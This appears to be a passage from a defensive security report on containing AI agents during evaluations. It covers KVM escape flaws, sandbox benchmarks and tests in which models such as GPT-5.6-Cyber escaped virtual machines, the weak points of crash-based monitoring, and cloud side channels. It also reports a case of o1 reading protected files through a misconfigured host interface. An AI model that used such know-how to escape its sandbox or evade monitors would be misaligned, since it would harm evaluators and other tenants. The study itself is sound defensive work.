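Renting whole servers without the provider's hypervisor is the safer option. The evaluator can then run microVMs directly on the hardware and turn nested virtualisation off. An escape would still reach the evaluator's other runs on that server, but no other customer's guests would be there. If this costs too much, the evaluator should at least check whether the provider lets other customers on the same hosts use nested virtualisation. Ubuntu's *Januscape Linux vulnerability mitigations available* warns that another tenant could compromise a customer's machine if the provider allows nested virtualisation.

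The settings are easy to get wrong. VirtFusion says that current Linux kernels enable nested virtualisation by default on both Intel and AMD hosts. Terra Security, whose researcher Oren Yomtov discovered CVE-2026-99312, surveyed cloud providers and found that many were not vulnerable because they had not enabled nested virtualisation on AMD.

### The exposure window of CVE-2026-99312

An exposure window is the period in which a running system has a flaw. It starts when developers introduce the flaw and ends when the system's operator installs a fix. The risk changes during the window as more people learn about the flaw.

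The public timeline for CVE-2026-99312 is unusually complete. A 2022 fix for a different security flaw introduced it into the kernel, where it remained for just under four years.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the maintainers knew |
|---|---|---|
| 21 October | KVM's maintainers receive the report | 0 |
| 2 November | They merge a fix | 12 |
| 17 November | Fixed kernels come out | 27 |
| 18 November | Terra Security publishes its research | 28 |
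| 21 November | Debian's stable releases still lack the fix | 31 |

The flaw had existed for more than 1,400 days before it was reported, so the 27 days from report to fixed kernels make up only about 2% of the window. Faster repair would have shortened the window very little. But a day of delay after publication is much more dangerous than an average day before it, because anyone could read about the flaw after 18 November, while nobody may have known about it in the earlier years.

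The 15 days between the merging of the fix and the release of fixed kernels created a separate risk. Linux developers work in public, so a skilled reader could have seen the change and worked out which flaw it fixed before most operators had a fixed kernel to install.

The kernel developers' release date is also only the earliest date an operator could be safe. Most operators get their kernels from a distribution, a packaged version of Linux such as Debian or Ubuntu, and have to wait for it to add the fix. Elektronyk's *Chyba v KVM na procesorech AMD* reported that the distributions did not yet have fixed kernels and recommended turning off nested virtualisation until they did. KBY Technologies' *KVM CVE-2026-99312* (2026) found Debian's stable releases still vulnerable on 21 November, three days after publication. DigitalOcean did not have to wait because it applied a live patch, which changes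 a kernel while it is running.

Januscape followed a similar course. Antipov's *16 лет в коде* (2026) reports that the fix entered the main version of Linux on 19 June and that the fixed stable kernels came out on 4 July. Cozystack's *Security Advisory — CVE-2026-53359 ("Januscape")* (2026) dates publication to 6 July and warns that Talos, another Linux distribution, had no fixed release yet. Cozystack calls the published code a working exploit, but Antipov says it only crashes the host. Kim says an unpublished version takes control of the host. UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* reports no known attacks.

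Levrard (2026), in *CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape) patch campaign*, wrote that the French provider OVHcloud received the alert on 7 July and then took a week to fix all its KVM hosts, tens of thousands of machines. The company did not wait for official kernels because it could not control how long that would take. It also decided against live patching, because a kernel that accepts live patches is easier to tamper with and a faulty patch could destabilise the whole fleet. DigitalOcean used live patching in November, so its customers did not have to do anything. Both choices are defensible, but they affect customers running long jobs differently.

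Akamai, another cloud provider, faces the same problem with routine updates. Kutlay (2026) explained in *Keeping a Hypervisor Fleet Up to Date with Minimal Customer Disruption* that software updates often require restarting the hypervisor, and that the provider then has to move guests to other servers, which can disrupt them. Some evaluation runs last more than a day, so a restart could destroy many hours of work. An evaluator should decide in advance whether to stop its runs for an urgent fix, so that nobody has to make that decision under pressure.

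Some Linux distributions take much longer than a week to ship a fix. VirtFusion recorded that Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 had a fix for Zapscape on 22 July, one day after the Linux developers merged it. On 8 August, 18 days after the merge, two supported Ubuntu releases and Debian 12 still had no fix.

### Why the ratings differ

DigitalOcean treated CVE-2026-99312 as critical. The Linux kernel's security team scored it 8.8 out of 10, while the Linux vendor Red Hat gave it a preliminary score of 5.6, or "Moderate".

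The two scores use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which combines how easy an attack is with how much harm it does. The kernel team's score of 8.8 is based on the assumption that the attack is not complex and can seriously harm confidentiality, integrity and availability. KBY Technologies reported that Red Hat rated the attack as complex. In the CVSS formula, that change alone lowers the score to 7.8, and removing the harm to confidentiality and integrity as well lowers it to exactly 5.6. This matches a report in The Hacker News that Red Hat had counted only denial of service, meaning that an attacker could crash the host but not read or change its data.

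Red Hat's assumption is hard to reconcile with the evidence. Terra Security's researchers used an ordinary rented virtual machine to read about 127 gigabytes of memory from a DigitalOcean host. They also changed the host kernel's memory on a server of their own. The attack may well be complex, but its effects go beyond a crash.

DigitalOcean was also rating the flaw's risk to its own hosts, whereas CVSS rates a flaw in general. Those hosts had AMD processors and nested virtualisation, they held other customers' data, and the company had confirmed that the attack worked on them, so "critical" is the right rating for hosts like these.

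KBY Technologies argues that the realistic risk is much lower on a host with one tenant who controls every guest, because an attacker would already need to be inside one of them. This reasoning is sensible for most companies but does not apply to an AI evaluation, where the evaluator deliberately puts a possibly hostile agent inside a guest. A dedicated server protects other customers from that agent but does not reduce the risk to the evaluator's own host.

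Ratings also diverged for ITScape. OSV's *CVE-2026-46316* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws, gives it 9.3, while Red Hat's *CVE-2026-46316* describes the main impact as possible instability or denial of service, although Kim's demonstration had created a file on the host with full administrator rights. Red Hat does not always take the milder view, since its *CVE-2026-53359* rates Januscape "Important" and says an attacker might run code on the host. An operator who schedules repairs by a single vendor's rating could leave a serious escape until last. Anyone running hostile code should treat every flaw that crosses from guest to host as urgent, whatever its score.

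### A comparison of sandbox engines

Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared five sandbox products for running AI-written code, each of which uses a different engine to isolate the code. They counted the flaws in each engine that were published between May 2024 and May 2026 and checked how quickly the products adopted the fixes.

| Engine and type | Published flaws | Escapes or potential escapes | Product tested | State of the product's engine in May 2026 |
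|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker (microVM) | 2 | 2 | e2b | Self-hosted version unchanged for 399 days; hosted version not public |
| Cloud Hypervisor (microVM) | 2 | 1 | arrakis | Unchanged for 471 days |
| libkrun (microVM) | 0 | 0 | microsandbox | Updated every 1–3 months |
| gVisor (second kernel) | 3 | 0 | gVisor | Current |
| runc (container) | 4 | 4 | daytona | Current in the default installation |

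Andronchik and Lokhmakov call the two Firecracker flaws from 2026 the first published escapes from Firecracker, although their history also lists a potential one from before 2021. Neither 2026 flaw came with a demonstrated takeover of a host. The potential escape from Cloud Hypervisor was the first for that hypervisor.

The developers of Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor released every fix on the day the flaw was announced, as did runc's developers for 15 of its 16 recorded flaws. They kept the flaws private until the fixes were ready, so these dates are weak evidence of how quickly they made the repairs. gVisor's developers instead released the fixes for four recent flaws between 165 and 458 days before the flaws appeared in the public catalogue, so users who stayed up to date were protected before anyone announced a problem.

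The products built on these engines were often much slower to adopt fixes. Arrakis still used a version of Cloud Hypervisor from February 2025, 12 releases behind the latest. It had lacked the fix for a serious host data leak for at least 90 days and the fix for the potential escape for at least a week. The self-hosted version of e2b had lacked a Firecracker fix for at least 44 days. Daytona, whose container engine had the most escapes, was up to date because its default installation gets runc through Docker.

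A strong engine in an outdated product may thus be worse than a weaker one with current fixes. The comparison does not show how often this is the case, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov decline to combine their measurements into one ranking. gVisor was the only product that met their standard for resistance to escapes without reservations. It had no published escapes in the two years and undergoes continuous public fuzzing, in which a program feeds the software huge numbers of unusual inputs to find errors.

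These results apply to an operator who runs untrusted code on infrastructure that it trusts. Andronchik and Lokhmakov exclude side channels, isolation between tenants, and attacks on the provider's management system. Their comparison is useful for containing an agent on the evaluator's own servers, but it does not show how well a shared cloud protects an evaluator from other customers.

### What flaw counts can and cannot show

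A low count of published flaws may only mean that few people have looked for them. Libkrun had none, but it also had no public fuzzing and no academic study, so Andronchik and Lokhmakov left it out of their ranking. The kind of search also matters. Cloud Hypervisor's developers had written a fuzzing program for the part that contained the potential escape, but their automatic checks only built the program and never ran it. A security researcher from the Qubes OS project found the flaw by hand.

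The numbers are also too small to rank engines. Firecracker had two published escapes or potential escapes and runc had four. If each of those six flaws had been equally likely to turn up in either engine, a split at least this uneven would occur about 69% of the time. The good reasons to prefer a microVM to a container come from the design. A container depends on the whole host kernel, where the Linux developers recorded about 3,500 flaws in the same two years, compared with 11 in all five engines together.

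Counts of an engine's flaws leave out those in the layers beneath it. Firecracker's count of two excludes flaws in KVM, which Firecracker needs to keep guests apart. The study also ended in May 2026, before ITScape, Januscape, Zapscape and CVE-2026-99312. PwnEscape, a Linux kernel flaw, followed in October. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that researchers used it to read host memory from live sandboxes but ran code on the host only in a lab.

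This series appeared mainly because people found more flaws in KVM in 2026, not because KVM became less secure. The flaws with known starting dates were all at least two years old, and Kim alone found two of them. Each fix made an updated host somewhat safer than before. In earlier years, the same hosts looked safer than they were because nobody had published these flaws.

Disclosures show that on 1 January 2026, even with every available update installed, an AMD host with a current kernel and nested virtualisation had at least three flaws that let a guest reach the host: Januscape, Zapscape and CVE-2026-99312. The same had been true every day for about three years. Customers on this common type of host were protected only because attackers did not know of the flaws or did not use them.

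Code in a guest can escape only if it has information about a flaw or can discover one, it has the rights needed to exploit the flaw, and the host has the vulnerable feature turned on and no fix installed. Published counts of flaws do not measure how likely any of these conditions is. An evaluator can control the rights and sometimes the features, and can ask the provider when it finished fixing Januscape and CVE-2026-99312. Those dates are better evidence of the risk from the next flaw than the number of past flaws in the hypervisor.

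## Tests of sandboxes against AI agents

An evaluator can judge a sandbox by how much skill, time and money an attacker needs to get out, much as makers of safes rate them by how many minutes they resist a burglar with good tools. RAND's security levels also use the attacker's budget to rate security.

In an agent evaluation, the evaluator supplies most of the effort needed to find a flaw in the sandbox. An ordinary attacker has to rent a machine and pay for the search. The agent starts inside the sandbox, often with administrator rights, and the evaluator pays for every hour it works. The token limit on a run therefore also limits the attacker's effort, and raising it to measure the model's full ability gives the agent more opportunity to find a flaw.

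Repetition adds to the effort as well. If each run has a probability p of ending in an escape, and the runs are independent, the probability of at least one escape in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The evaluator in the invented example collected 28,000 transcripts in two weeks. If each run had a 1 in 10,000 chance of escape, the probability of at least one escape would be about 94%. The true figure would probably be lower because runs are not independent, and a host that contains one copy of a model will often contain the others too. A test with only a few attempts could easily miss a per-run risk this small.

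### SandboxEscapeBench

Marchand and colleagues released SandboxEscapeBench in March 2026. Each of its 18 public scenarios is a container with a deliberate weakness. Four weaknesses are in the software that manages groups of containers, eight are in the software that runs a single container or in its settings, and six are in the Linux kernel. The agent has a command line inside the container and is told to read a file on the host machine, but is not told which weakness is present.

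In AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, an expert rated the scenarios from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need to solve them, and two others checked the ratings. The paper estimates that the hardest scenarios would take an experienced professional one to two hours. With 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the largest models did well at levels 1 and 2, which would take a professional less than half an hour. At level 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts. No model solved a scenario at level 4 or 5.

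Across all levels, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each escaped in about half of their attempts, and many attempts cost only about a dollar. RAND's weakest attackers, with a budget of $1,000, could afford hundreds of attempts. A badly configured container is therefore a very weak boundary against these models.

Averaged over many different weaknesses, success rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the token budget. But an agent may fail to exploit a particular weakness at every budget up to some point and then succeed, so its failure at a low budget does not show that it would fail at a higher one.

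Marchand and colleagues also told two models which weakness was present. This roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on the hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5's. Publishing a real flaw gives agents a similar hint, so it could help some models much more than others.

A low score can also reflect a lack of persistence. GPT-5.2 escaped in only 27% of its attempts, but in 92% of its failures it stopped before using up its tokens. Opus 4.5 never did this. An evaluator who tested a sandbox only with GPT-5.2 could easily overestimate the sandbox's strength.

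Within two months of the benchmark's publication, Marchand and colleagues tested newer models with 100 million tokens per attempt. In the table, each model is assumed to have made the full 90 attempts.

| Model | Escapes | Failures | Failures in which the sandbox crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 76 (84%) | 14 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 60 (67%) | 30 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 (66%) | 31 | 20 |
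| GPT-5.5 | 58 (64%) | 32 | 15 |

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, solved every scenario at least once. Some of the improvement over the first round may come from a budget 40 times as large. The crashes happened when agents broke their own sandboxes while trying to escape, typically early in the attempt. Marchand and colleagues count them as failures because a crash would attract attention in a real deployment.

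AISI reports that every successful breakout in the first round used a flaw that was already public. This mostly reflects the benchmark's design, since its public scenarios contain only known kinds of weakness. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether an agent would find a new flaw in an up-to-date system. However, during development, models found four ways out that the designers had not intended, some of them through default login details in the virtual machine around the container, which suggests that agents search widely.

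### The Trail of Bits test

In August 2026, the security company Trail of Bits tested a stronger boundary. One of its engineers had early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for cybersecurity work, and asked it to escape from the kind of virtual machine he normally used as a sandbox, a QEMU and KVM guest on his Linux development machine. He updated the host further after each round, according to Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*.

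| State of the host | Result | Flaws the agent used |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel without recent fixes | Host locked up after about an hour | Januscape, already public |
| Latest kernel for Debian 12 | Escape | Two in a networking library, both already fixed by its developers but not in Debian 12 |
| QEMU and the networking library rebuilt from the newest source | Escape after about 12 hours of work | Three previously unknown, and one that the Linux developers had fixed but the host's kernel still had |
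| Firecracker in place of QEMU | Host locked up, no escape | Kernel flaws that the Linux developers had already fixed |

Trail of Bits counts the first round as an escape, but the agent only crashed the host. The engineer is confident that the agent would have escaped after some more work, which is plausible given the later rounds. The two actual escapes still show that an agent can get out of an ordinary virtual machine with very little human help, as the engineer mainly restarted the computer when it locked up.

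The third round matters most for cloud providers, because the agent found three flaws that nobody could yet have fixed. When Trail of Bits published its results, one had been fixed in the main version of Linux, but the other two, in QEMU and the networking library, were still unfixed.

The conditions favoured the agent in several ways. The engineer used his development machine, which ran an older Linux distribution, and he had switched off the kernel's protections against some processor flaws. The agent tried to exploit this but found the results too unreliable, and none of the flaws behind the final escape depended on it, so the setting probably matters less than it first appears. More importantly, the agent started on the host and connected to the guest from there, so it could keep working after the guest crashed. It may also have been able to look up details of the host that an agent inside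 a guest would have to work out. The engineer chose this arrangement because he expected crashes, and accepted that it made cheating possible.

The Firecracker result is encouraging but weak. It comes from one model and one host, and the engineer thinks the agent might have escaped with more time.

### The Vercel challenge and PwnEscape

Vercel, a cloud company, sells sandboxes for running untrusted code, including code from AI agents. Each sandbox is a Firecracker microVM on a server that Vercel rents whole from AWS, and a firewall on the host controls outgoing traffic. From 18 August to 1 September 2026, Vercel (2026) offered researchers up to $1 million in total for breaking either the microVM or the firewall. The highest reward for one report was $50,000, for reading or changing another customer's data. Researchers had to demonstrate the effect on a live system, and escaping from a container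 into the microVM around it did not count.

Before the challenge, Vercel's chief technology officer had tested the product with an open-weight model without safeguards. The model studied the guest's kernel, built a virtual machine to try out its ideas and wrote a fuzzing program, but did not escape.

Guillermo Rauch, Vercel's chief executive, hoped the challenge would bring transparency about "what frontier models can and cannot do", according to The Stack's *vercel puts 1m on the table for hackers to escape its sandbox*. A prize contest is not a very good way to measure that because it rewards successes, so it does not show how many attempts failed or how much of the work people did rather than models. It is much better evidence about Vercel's sandbox, which strangers with a financial incentive attacked for two weeks.

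Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai found PwnEscape, a flaw in the Linux kernel's networking code, using a research system whose main reasoning engine was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Yibelo told The Hacker News that the researchers directed the investigation, challenged the model's findings and checked the interesting ones on their own machines. PwnEscape therefore shows what skilled people can find with an agent's help, whereas in the Trail of Bits test the agent did nearly all the work.

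Yibelo showed three effects of the flaw, but only one of them on Vercel's production servers:

- Reading host memory worked on the production servers, and Vercel confirmed it. A guest could read about 32 bytes at a time and repeat this as often as it liked.
- Crashing the host worked on Yibelo's own machines, which he had set up to match Vercel's. A crash would have stopped every sandbox on that host.
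- Taking full control of the host also worked only on his own machines. Yibelo said explicitly that he was not claiming to have done this in any provider's production environment.

Reading about 32 bytes at a time, an attacker would need some 34 million repetitions to copy one gibibyte. Stealing a large model's weights this way would be slow, but many encryption keys are only 32 bytes long. Vercel said in its report on the challenge that nobody had shown they could read a customer's files, secrets or application data, but a guest that can read the host's memory has already crossed the boundary meant to protect other tenants.

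Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) dates Rauch's public confirmation to 3 October. Rauch said the flaw was in KVM, but the details published on 15 October placed it in the networking code. Linux developers had merged a fix by then. The developer who wrote it called it a "defence in depth measure", and it did not include a fuller check on incoming traffic. Guyot's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* (2026) reported that by 19 October hosting companies had begun restarting servers and Debian was publishing fixes.

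In August, GPT-5.6-Cyber failed to escape from Firecracker, but in November pwn.ai published a demonstration of an attack on it. OpenNET's *Выход из виртуального окружения Firecracker* (2026) reports that the attack used PwnEscape to run code on the host with full administrator rights. According to iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout*, the flaw is in the host's kernel, so Firecracker's small size did not protect against it.

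### Can shared clouds hold such agents?

These results suggest an argument that agents can break virtual machines, so shared clouds cannot hold them. The argument needs four premises:

1. An agent under evaluation will try to leave its sandbox.
2. With enough time, it can break out of an ordinary virtual machine.
3. A cloud provider's virtual machines are no harder to break than the ones in the tests.
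4. Nobody will notice and stop the agent in time.

The tests provide little evidence about the first premise, because their designers told the agents to escape, which most evaluations do not do. But an evaluator should not assume that an agent will try to escape only if told to, especially in a hacking test. Marchand and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which OpenAI's model o1, during a hacking challenge, found a badly configured control interface on the evaluation host and used it to read protected files.

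The second premise is now well supported. The Trail of Bits test used only one machine, but one is enough to show that something is possible. The other two premises are much less certain, and they are the ones that a provider's or evaluator's defences could affect.

Installing updates promptly would have prevented the crash in the first round of the Trail of Bits test and the escape in the second. It might also have disrupted the third, because one of the four flaws already had a fix in the main version of Linux, but the agent might have found a substitute. Large providers such as DigitalOcean and OVHcloud can patch faster than Debian 12 did.

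Even so, OVHcloud took a week to update its hosts against Januscape, while GPT-5.6-Cyber needed about an hour to build an attack that used the same flaw to crash a host. Updates also don't protect against flaws that the software's developers don't know about. Vercel's servers were exposed to PwnEscape although pwn.ai could find no configuration mistake in them, and DigitalOcean's were similarly exposed to CVE-2026-99312. Patching makes an escape harder because the attacker has to find a new flaw, but in August an agent found one in about 12 hours.

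Firecracker, which has a minimal design, withstood two agents working largely alone, and Trail of Bits recommends it as a starting point, but PwnEscape later bypassed the whole design. Minimal designs are still worth having because they would have eliminated the QEMU flaws in the Trail of Bits test, but the provider must also reduce what the host's kernel does for its guests.

**Monitoring.** Failed escapes can be easy to notice. The sandbox crashed in 68 of the newer models' 107 failures on SandboxEscapeBench, and GPT-5.6-Cyber locked up its host in at least two rounds. In a cloud, either event should raise an alarm, and an evaluator who stops the agent at the first alarm prevents it from correcting its mistakes. The Trail of Bits engineer instead restarted the machine so that the agent could continue.

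An alarm triggered only by crashes would not be enough, though. If Mythos Preview made 90 attempts, such an alarm would have caught the 14 that failed and missed the 76 that succeeded. Real hosts are harder targets than the benchmark's containers, so an agent would probably crash them more often before it succeeded, but reading memory may not cause a crash.

An evaluator can see more than a cloud provider normally can, because the agent's commands pass through the evaluation program. A monitor in that program could stop a run when the agent starts to study the host instead of working on its task. This is promising, particularly for evaluations unrelated to hacking, because in a hacking test much of the agent's legitimate work looks like an attack. SandboxEscapeBench had no monitoring or intrusion detection, so it does not measure how many escapes a monitor would have prevented.

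**Time limits.** A six-hour limit would have ended the third round of the Trail of Bits test before the escape. Trail of Bits recommends limiting agents' time and giving them a clean environment for each use.

Short time limits conflict with the purpose of many evaluations because they understate what a model can do. Thousands of short runs also give agents a lot of time in total. A sensible compromise would be to run short, ordinary tests on shared servers and long hacking tests on hosts with no other tenants. Later models will probably find flaws faster, so a time limit that is safe for one model may be too long for the next.

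The four defences work best together. On a patched host with a microVM, an agent has to find a new flaw in a small amount of code, without causing a crash, before its time runs out. That is far harder than what GPT-5.6-Cyber did in August, and no agent is publicly known to have done it alone. Shared clouds may therefore still be able to hold agents, but an ordinary virtual machine should not be the only barrier between a capable hacking agent and other people's data.

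The argument also leaves out exits that do not involve the virtual machine, such as the one in the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. In October 2026 the security startup AIR described a separate flaw in the network filter of Vercel's sandboxes. Smalley (2026) reported in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that the flaw could let an agent send data outside the approved networks.

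## Side channels and covert channels between customers

A program can learn about other customers' programs on the same hardware without breaking out of its virtual machine. Programs that share hardware affect each other's speed, and one program's data can leave traces that another can detect. When a victim leaks data this way unintentionally, the leak is called a side channel. A covert channel can use the same circuits, but the sender is deliberately signalling to an accomplice.

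A side channel threatens confidentiality because another customer might use it to obtain, for example, the evaluator's encryption key, even if the evaluator's software works as intended. An agent could break containment by using a covert channel to send data past a correctly configured network filter, though only to an accomplice on the same hardware. Preventing such leaks is part of Lampson's confinement problem. Covert channels are usually faster than side channels because a cooperating sender can make its signal as clear as the receiver needs.

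These leaks are a minor risk on a personal computer, where anyone who can run hostile code has easier ways to steal data. As Raymakers points out in *Spectre in the real world*, the business of cloud providers is to let strangers run code on shared servers, so the risk to them is greater.

### How shared hardware carries information

AWS illustrates side channels with a program that checks a password one character at a time and stops at the first mistake. The program takes slightly longer to reject a guess that begins correctly, so its response time reveals part of the password. Hardware can leak information in a similar way.

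A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. If two tenants share a cache, one tenant's data can push out the other's. The second tenant may notice that its next access to that data is slower, and this delay reveals a little about what the first tenant was doing.

Speculative execution can leak the data itself. To save time, a processor guesses what a program will do next and starts work on it. It throws away the results of wrong guesses, but by then it may have cached data that the program is not allowed to read. Researchers disclosed the first flaws of this kind, Spectre and Meltdown, in January 2018.

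A new customer can read a previous customer's data if the provider reassigns memory without erasing it. Accessing one row of memory cells very frequently can also change bits in a neighbouring row. This effect, known as Rowhammer, corrupts data but does not directly reveal it.

Accelerators in the same server exchange data over fast links, such as Nvidia's NVLink. Heavy traffic from one program slows others on the same link, so a tenant can sometimes infer a neighbour's activity from its own transfer speeds.

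### The Rain study

In *Rain*, a paper for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues used AWS and Google Cloud to test whether leaks through speculative execution work on a busy commercial cloud. Many engineers had doubted this for years.

The researchers used ordinary customer accounts to rent older Intel servers from the production fleets of AWS and Google. Neither company gave them inside information about its hypervisor. To avoid putting other customers at risk, they reserved whole hosts and attacked only their own guests. Both companies confirmed that these hosts used the same hardware and software as shared ones, so the results apply to shared hosts too.

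The attack targeted the private key of a web server in another guest, which lets anyone who has it impersonate the server. On mostly idle Google Cloud hosts, the attack succeeded in 25 of 28 runs and took 14.2 hours on average. When Hertogh and colleagues added three guests that put heavy loads on the caches, disks and network, all 10 runs succeeded, with an average of 15.2 hours. The duration varied widely, with standard deviations of 16.2 hours on the idle hosts and 9.9 hours on the busy ones. VUSec, the Amsterdam research group behind the study, says the attack could also reveal which other guests were on the host and what programs they were running.

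These times do not include getting a virtual machine onto the victim's host, which a real attacker would have to do first. The researchers placed both guests there themselves. Having to share a host with the victim makes it harder to target a particular evaluator, though an attacker who wants any valuable key can be less selective.

The processor flaw behind the leak had been public since 2018, and both companies had installed the usual software defences. Hertogh and colleagues reported their attack in May 2025 and published it in August. By then Linux had a fix, which AWS and Google deployed. Google paid a $151,515 bounty, the first award at the highest tier of its cloud reward programme, according to SecurityWeek's *Researchers Earn $150,000 for L1TF Exploit Leaking Data From Public Cloud*.

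Newer Intel processors have a hardware fix for the 2018 flaw, but cloud providers keep servers for many years. From public specifications, Hertogh and colleagues estimated that 4 of AWS's 10 Intel-based general-purpose machine types, and 4 of Google's 20 Intel-based types, might use affected processors. An evaluator can avoid this particular flaw by renting a newer machine type for its sandboxes.

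Neither company's monitoring detected the attacks during several months of work, so an evaluator can't rely on the kind of warning a crashed sandbox gives.

### Why guest data leaked on Google Cloud and not on AWS

On AWS, the L1TF Reloaded attack revealed the existence of the two victim guests and some other information about the host, but no data from inside the guests. Saidi wrote in *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded* that the data of customers using the Nitro System was "not at risk" and that they did not need to take any action.

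Both companies already kept different customers from using the same processor core at the same time. This blocks many direct leaks between guests, but the hypervisor also runs on a guest's core. If the hypervisor can reach every guest's memory, a flaw that makes it fetch the wrong data may expose any of them.

AWS had removed guests' memory from the addresses its hypervisor can normally reach. Its documentation describes this separation as "natural immunity" to the 2018 flaw. In the Rain tests, Hertogh and colleagues looked for guest memory in the hypervisor's main map of the host and found none, which supports that description. But AWS did not tell them exactly what it removes, and they did not check whether guest data remained elsewhere, such as in buffers for disk and network traffic. AWS says it processes that traffic on separate hardware, which should leave fewer copies on the host.

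Google had relied more on fixes for specific weaknesses. Security Boulevard's *A New Security Threat to Public Clouds From Old Vulnerabilities* (2025) quotes a bulletin in which Google said it had mitigated the flaw in 2018 and had since been "researching the residual risk". In 2020, Google's engineers had tried to remove from KVM the kind of code that makes such an attack possible, but they missed the instance that the Rain attack used. Another defence, which Google has not made public, did not stop the theft but reduced the accuracy of the stolen bytes to about 50%, compared with 95% on AWS.

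A Google spokesperson told CyberScoop that the company had applied new fixes, including address space isolation (*Researchers determine old vulnerabilities pose real-world threat to sensitive data*). Address space isolation normally runs the hypervisor without access to sensitive data and gives it access only when necessary. This moved Google towards the type of defence that had worked at AWS.

AWS sponsored part of the study and Google paid for a host, according to Security Affairs' *$150K awarded for L1TF Reloaded exploit that bypasses cloud mitigations*, so both companies had an interest in its conclusions. However, the result embarrassed Google, both companies reproduced the attack on their own clouds, and their statements agree with the researchers on what leaked.

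### VMScape

In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich published VMScape, an attack that let a guest read the host memory of QEMU, the program that emulates devices on many hosts. SecurityWeek's *VMScape* reports that it read 32 bytes per second on an AMD Zen 4 processor. Finding and copying a disk encryption key took 1,092 seconds (about 18 minutes).

The weakness affected every generation of AMD's Zen processors, which date from 2017, and some older Intel processors. The laboratory demonstration used unmodified software in its default configuration. It exposed secrets in the host's device program, whereas Rain exposed another guest's memory. Leaking a disk key is still serious, because the key can unlock far more data than the leak could carry.

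The researchers disclosed the flaw privately in June 2025, and the main Linux distributions had fixes by the time of publication. Intel's *More Information on VMSCAPE* (2025) explains that its processors already had suitable protections, which Linux needed to apply to programs such as QEMU. Kaspersky considers a real attack on modern servers unlikely, partly because AMD's memory encryption adds protection, though only for guests that use it.

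### Leaks through accelerators

Rain and VMScape both exploited the server's main processor. During inference, the weights are mainly in the accelerators' memory, which has its own vulnerabilities.

The simplest way for data to leak between customers is through leftover memory. If a provider does not erase an accelerator before passing it to the next customer, that customer might find model weights still in its memory. They could read the weights directly, so the low speed of a side channel would not limit the theft. Renting a whole server does not remove the risk, because other customers use the server before and after. An evaluator should therefore ask how the provider clears its accelerators, and also overwrite their memory before returning the server.

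Customers can also share one GPU at the same time. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides a GPU into partitions for different users. According to *Spy in the GPU-box* (2022), each partition gets its own cache banks, memory controllers and paths to memory. Later work found that the partitions still shared some parts. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) describes a covert channel through a cache that stores address translations.

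*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) shows that partitions of Nvidia's GH200, a module that combines a processor and a GPU, also share the hardware that counts how often the GPU uses each area of main memory. Programs in separate partitions could use this hardware to communicate at about 8,500 bits per second. A spy could also tell which of several language models its neighbour was running, with around 90% accuracy, and estimate how many tokens the model had processed, with an average error of 4.6, but the attack did not recover the text.

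The tests used machines from CloudLab, a research facility, and Lambda, a commercial cloud. Nvidia acknowledged the findings but did not consider them a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted tenants do not share NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues replied that the leak does not require tenants to share NVLink. They are right about that, but Nvidia has a good case that the leak is coarse. It could help a competitor guess which type of model an evaluator is testing, but it would be a very poor way to steal the model. An evaluator of a large model can avoid the problem by using whole accelerators, since the model needs dozens of them anyway.

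Links between GPUs can leak data even if each customer has separate GPUs. Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) showed this in *NVBleed* on a local server and Google Cloud. Two cooperating programs on different GPUs communicated at about 70,000 bits per second by slowing each other's transfers. On Google Cloud, one virtual machine could detect traffic inside another, although the two had separate GPUs and did not communicate. It identified which 3D character the other machine was drawing with an F1 score of over 88% (F1 is a combined measure of false and missed identifications).

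The tests covered only the first two generations of NVLink, on Nvidia's P100 and V100 GPUs, and Zhang and colleagues left newer links to future work. A tenant who rents all eight GPUs in such a server does not share the server's internal links with other customers. Links to other servers need separate controls.

Memory bit flips threaten the accuracy of an evaluation as well as its isolation. *GPUHammer* (2025) was the first demonstration of Rowhammer on Nvidia GPUs with GDDR6, a type of graphics memory. It changed bits in a model's weights, which reduced the model's accuracy by up to 80%. Nvidia recommended error correction, which stores extra data so that the GPU can repair a single changed bit.

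Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) then showed in *GPUThor* that error correction was not enough. They tested four Nvidia workstation cards, including three from a cloud provider that gave no option to turn error correction on. Without error correction, they caused between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte, up to 500 times as many as the best earlier attack. On the fourth card, with error correction on, they caused an average of one error per hour that the GPU could detect but not repair. Each error made the GPU unusable until it was reset, which can take up to 20 minutes in a cloud. They also showed that a program without special rights could gain administrator rights.

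Lin and colleagues reported their findings to Nvidia in April 2026, and Nvidia planned to publish a notice on 25 August. Their results are for workstation cards with GDDR6 memory. Data-centre accelerators such as the GH200 use a different type of memory, so the same bit-flip rates may not apply to the hardware that runs the largest models. An evaluator should still avoid giving an agent one of the affected cards unless the task needs it, because the agent could attack the evaluator's own host even if no other customer uses the server.

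| Leak or fault | Where researchers demonstrated it | What remains if the evaluator rents whole servers |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | Production hosts at AWS and Google, with the researchers' own guests | Leaks between the evaluator's own guests |
| VMScape | Laboratory | Leaks from the host to the evaluator's own guests |
| GPU partitions | Research facility and Lambda's cloud | Leaks between the evaluator's own partitions |
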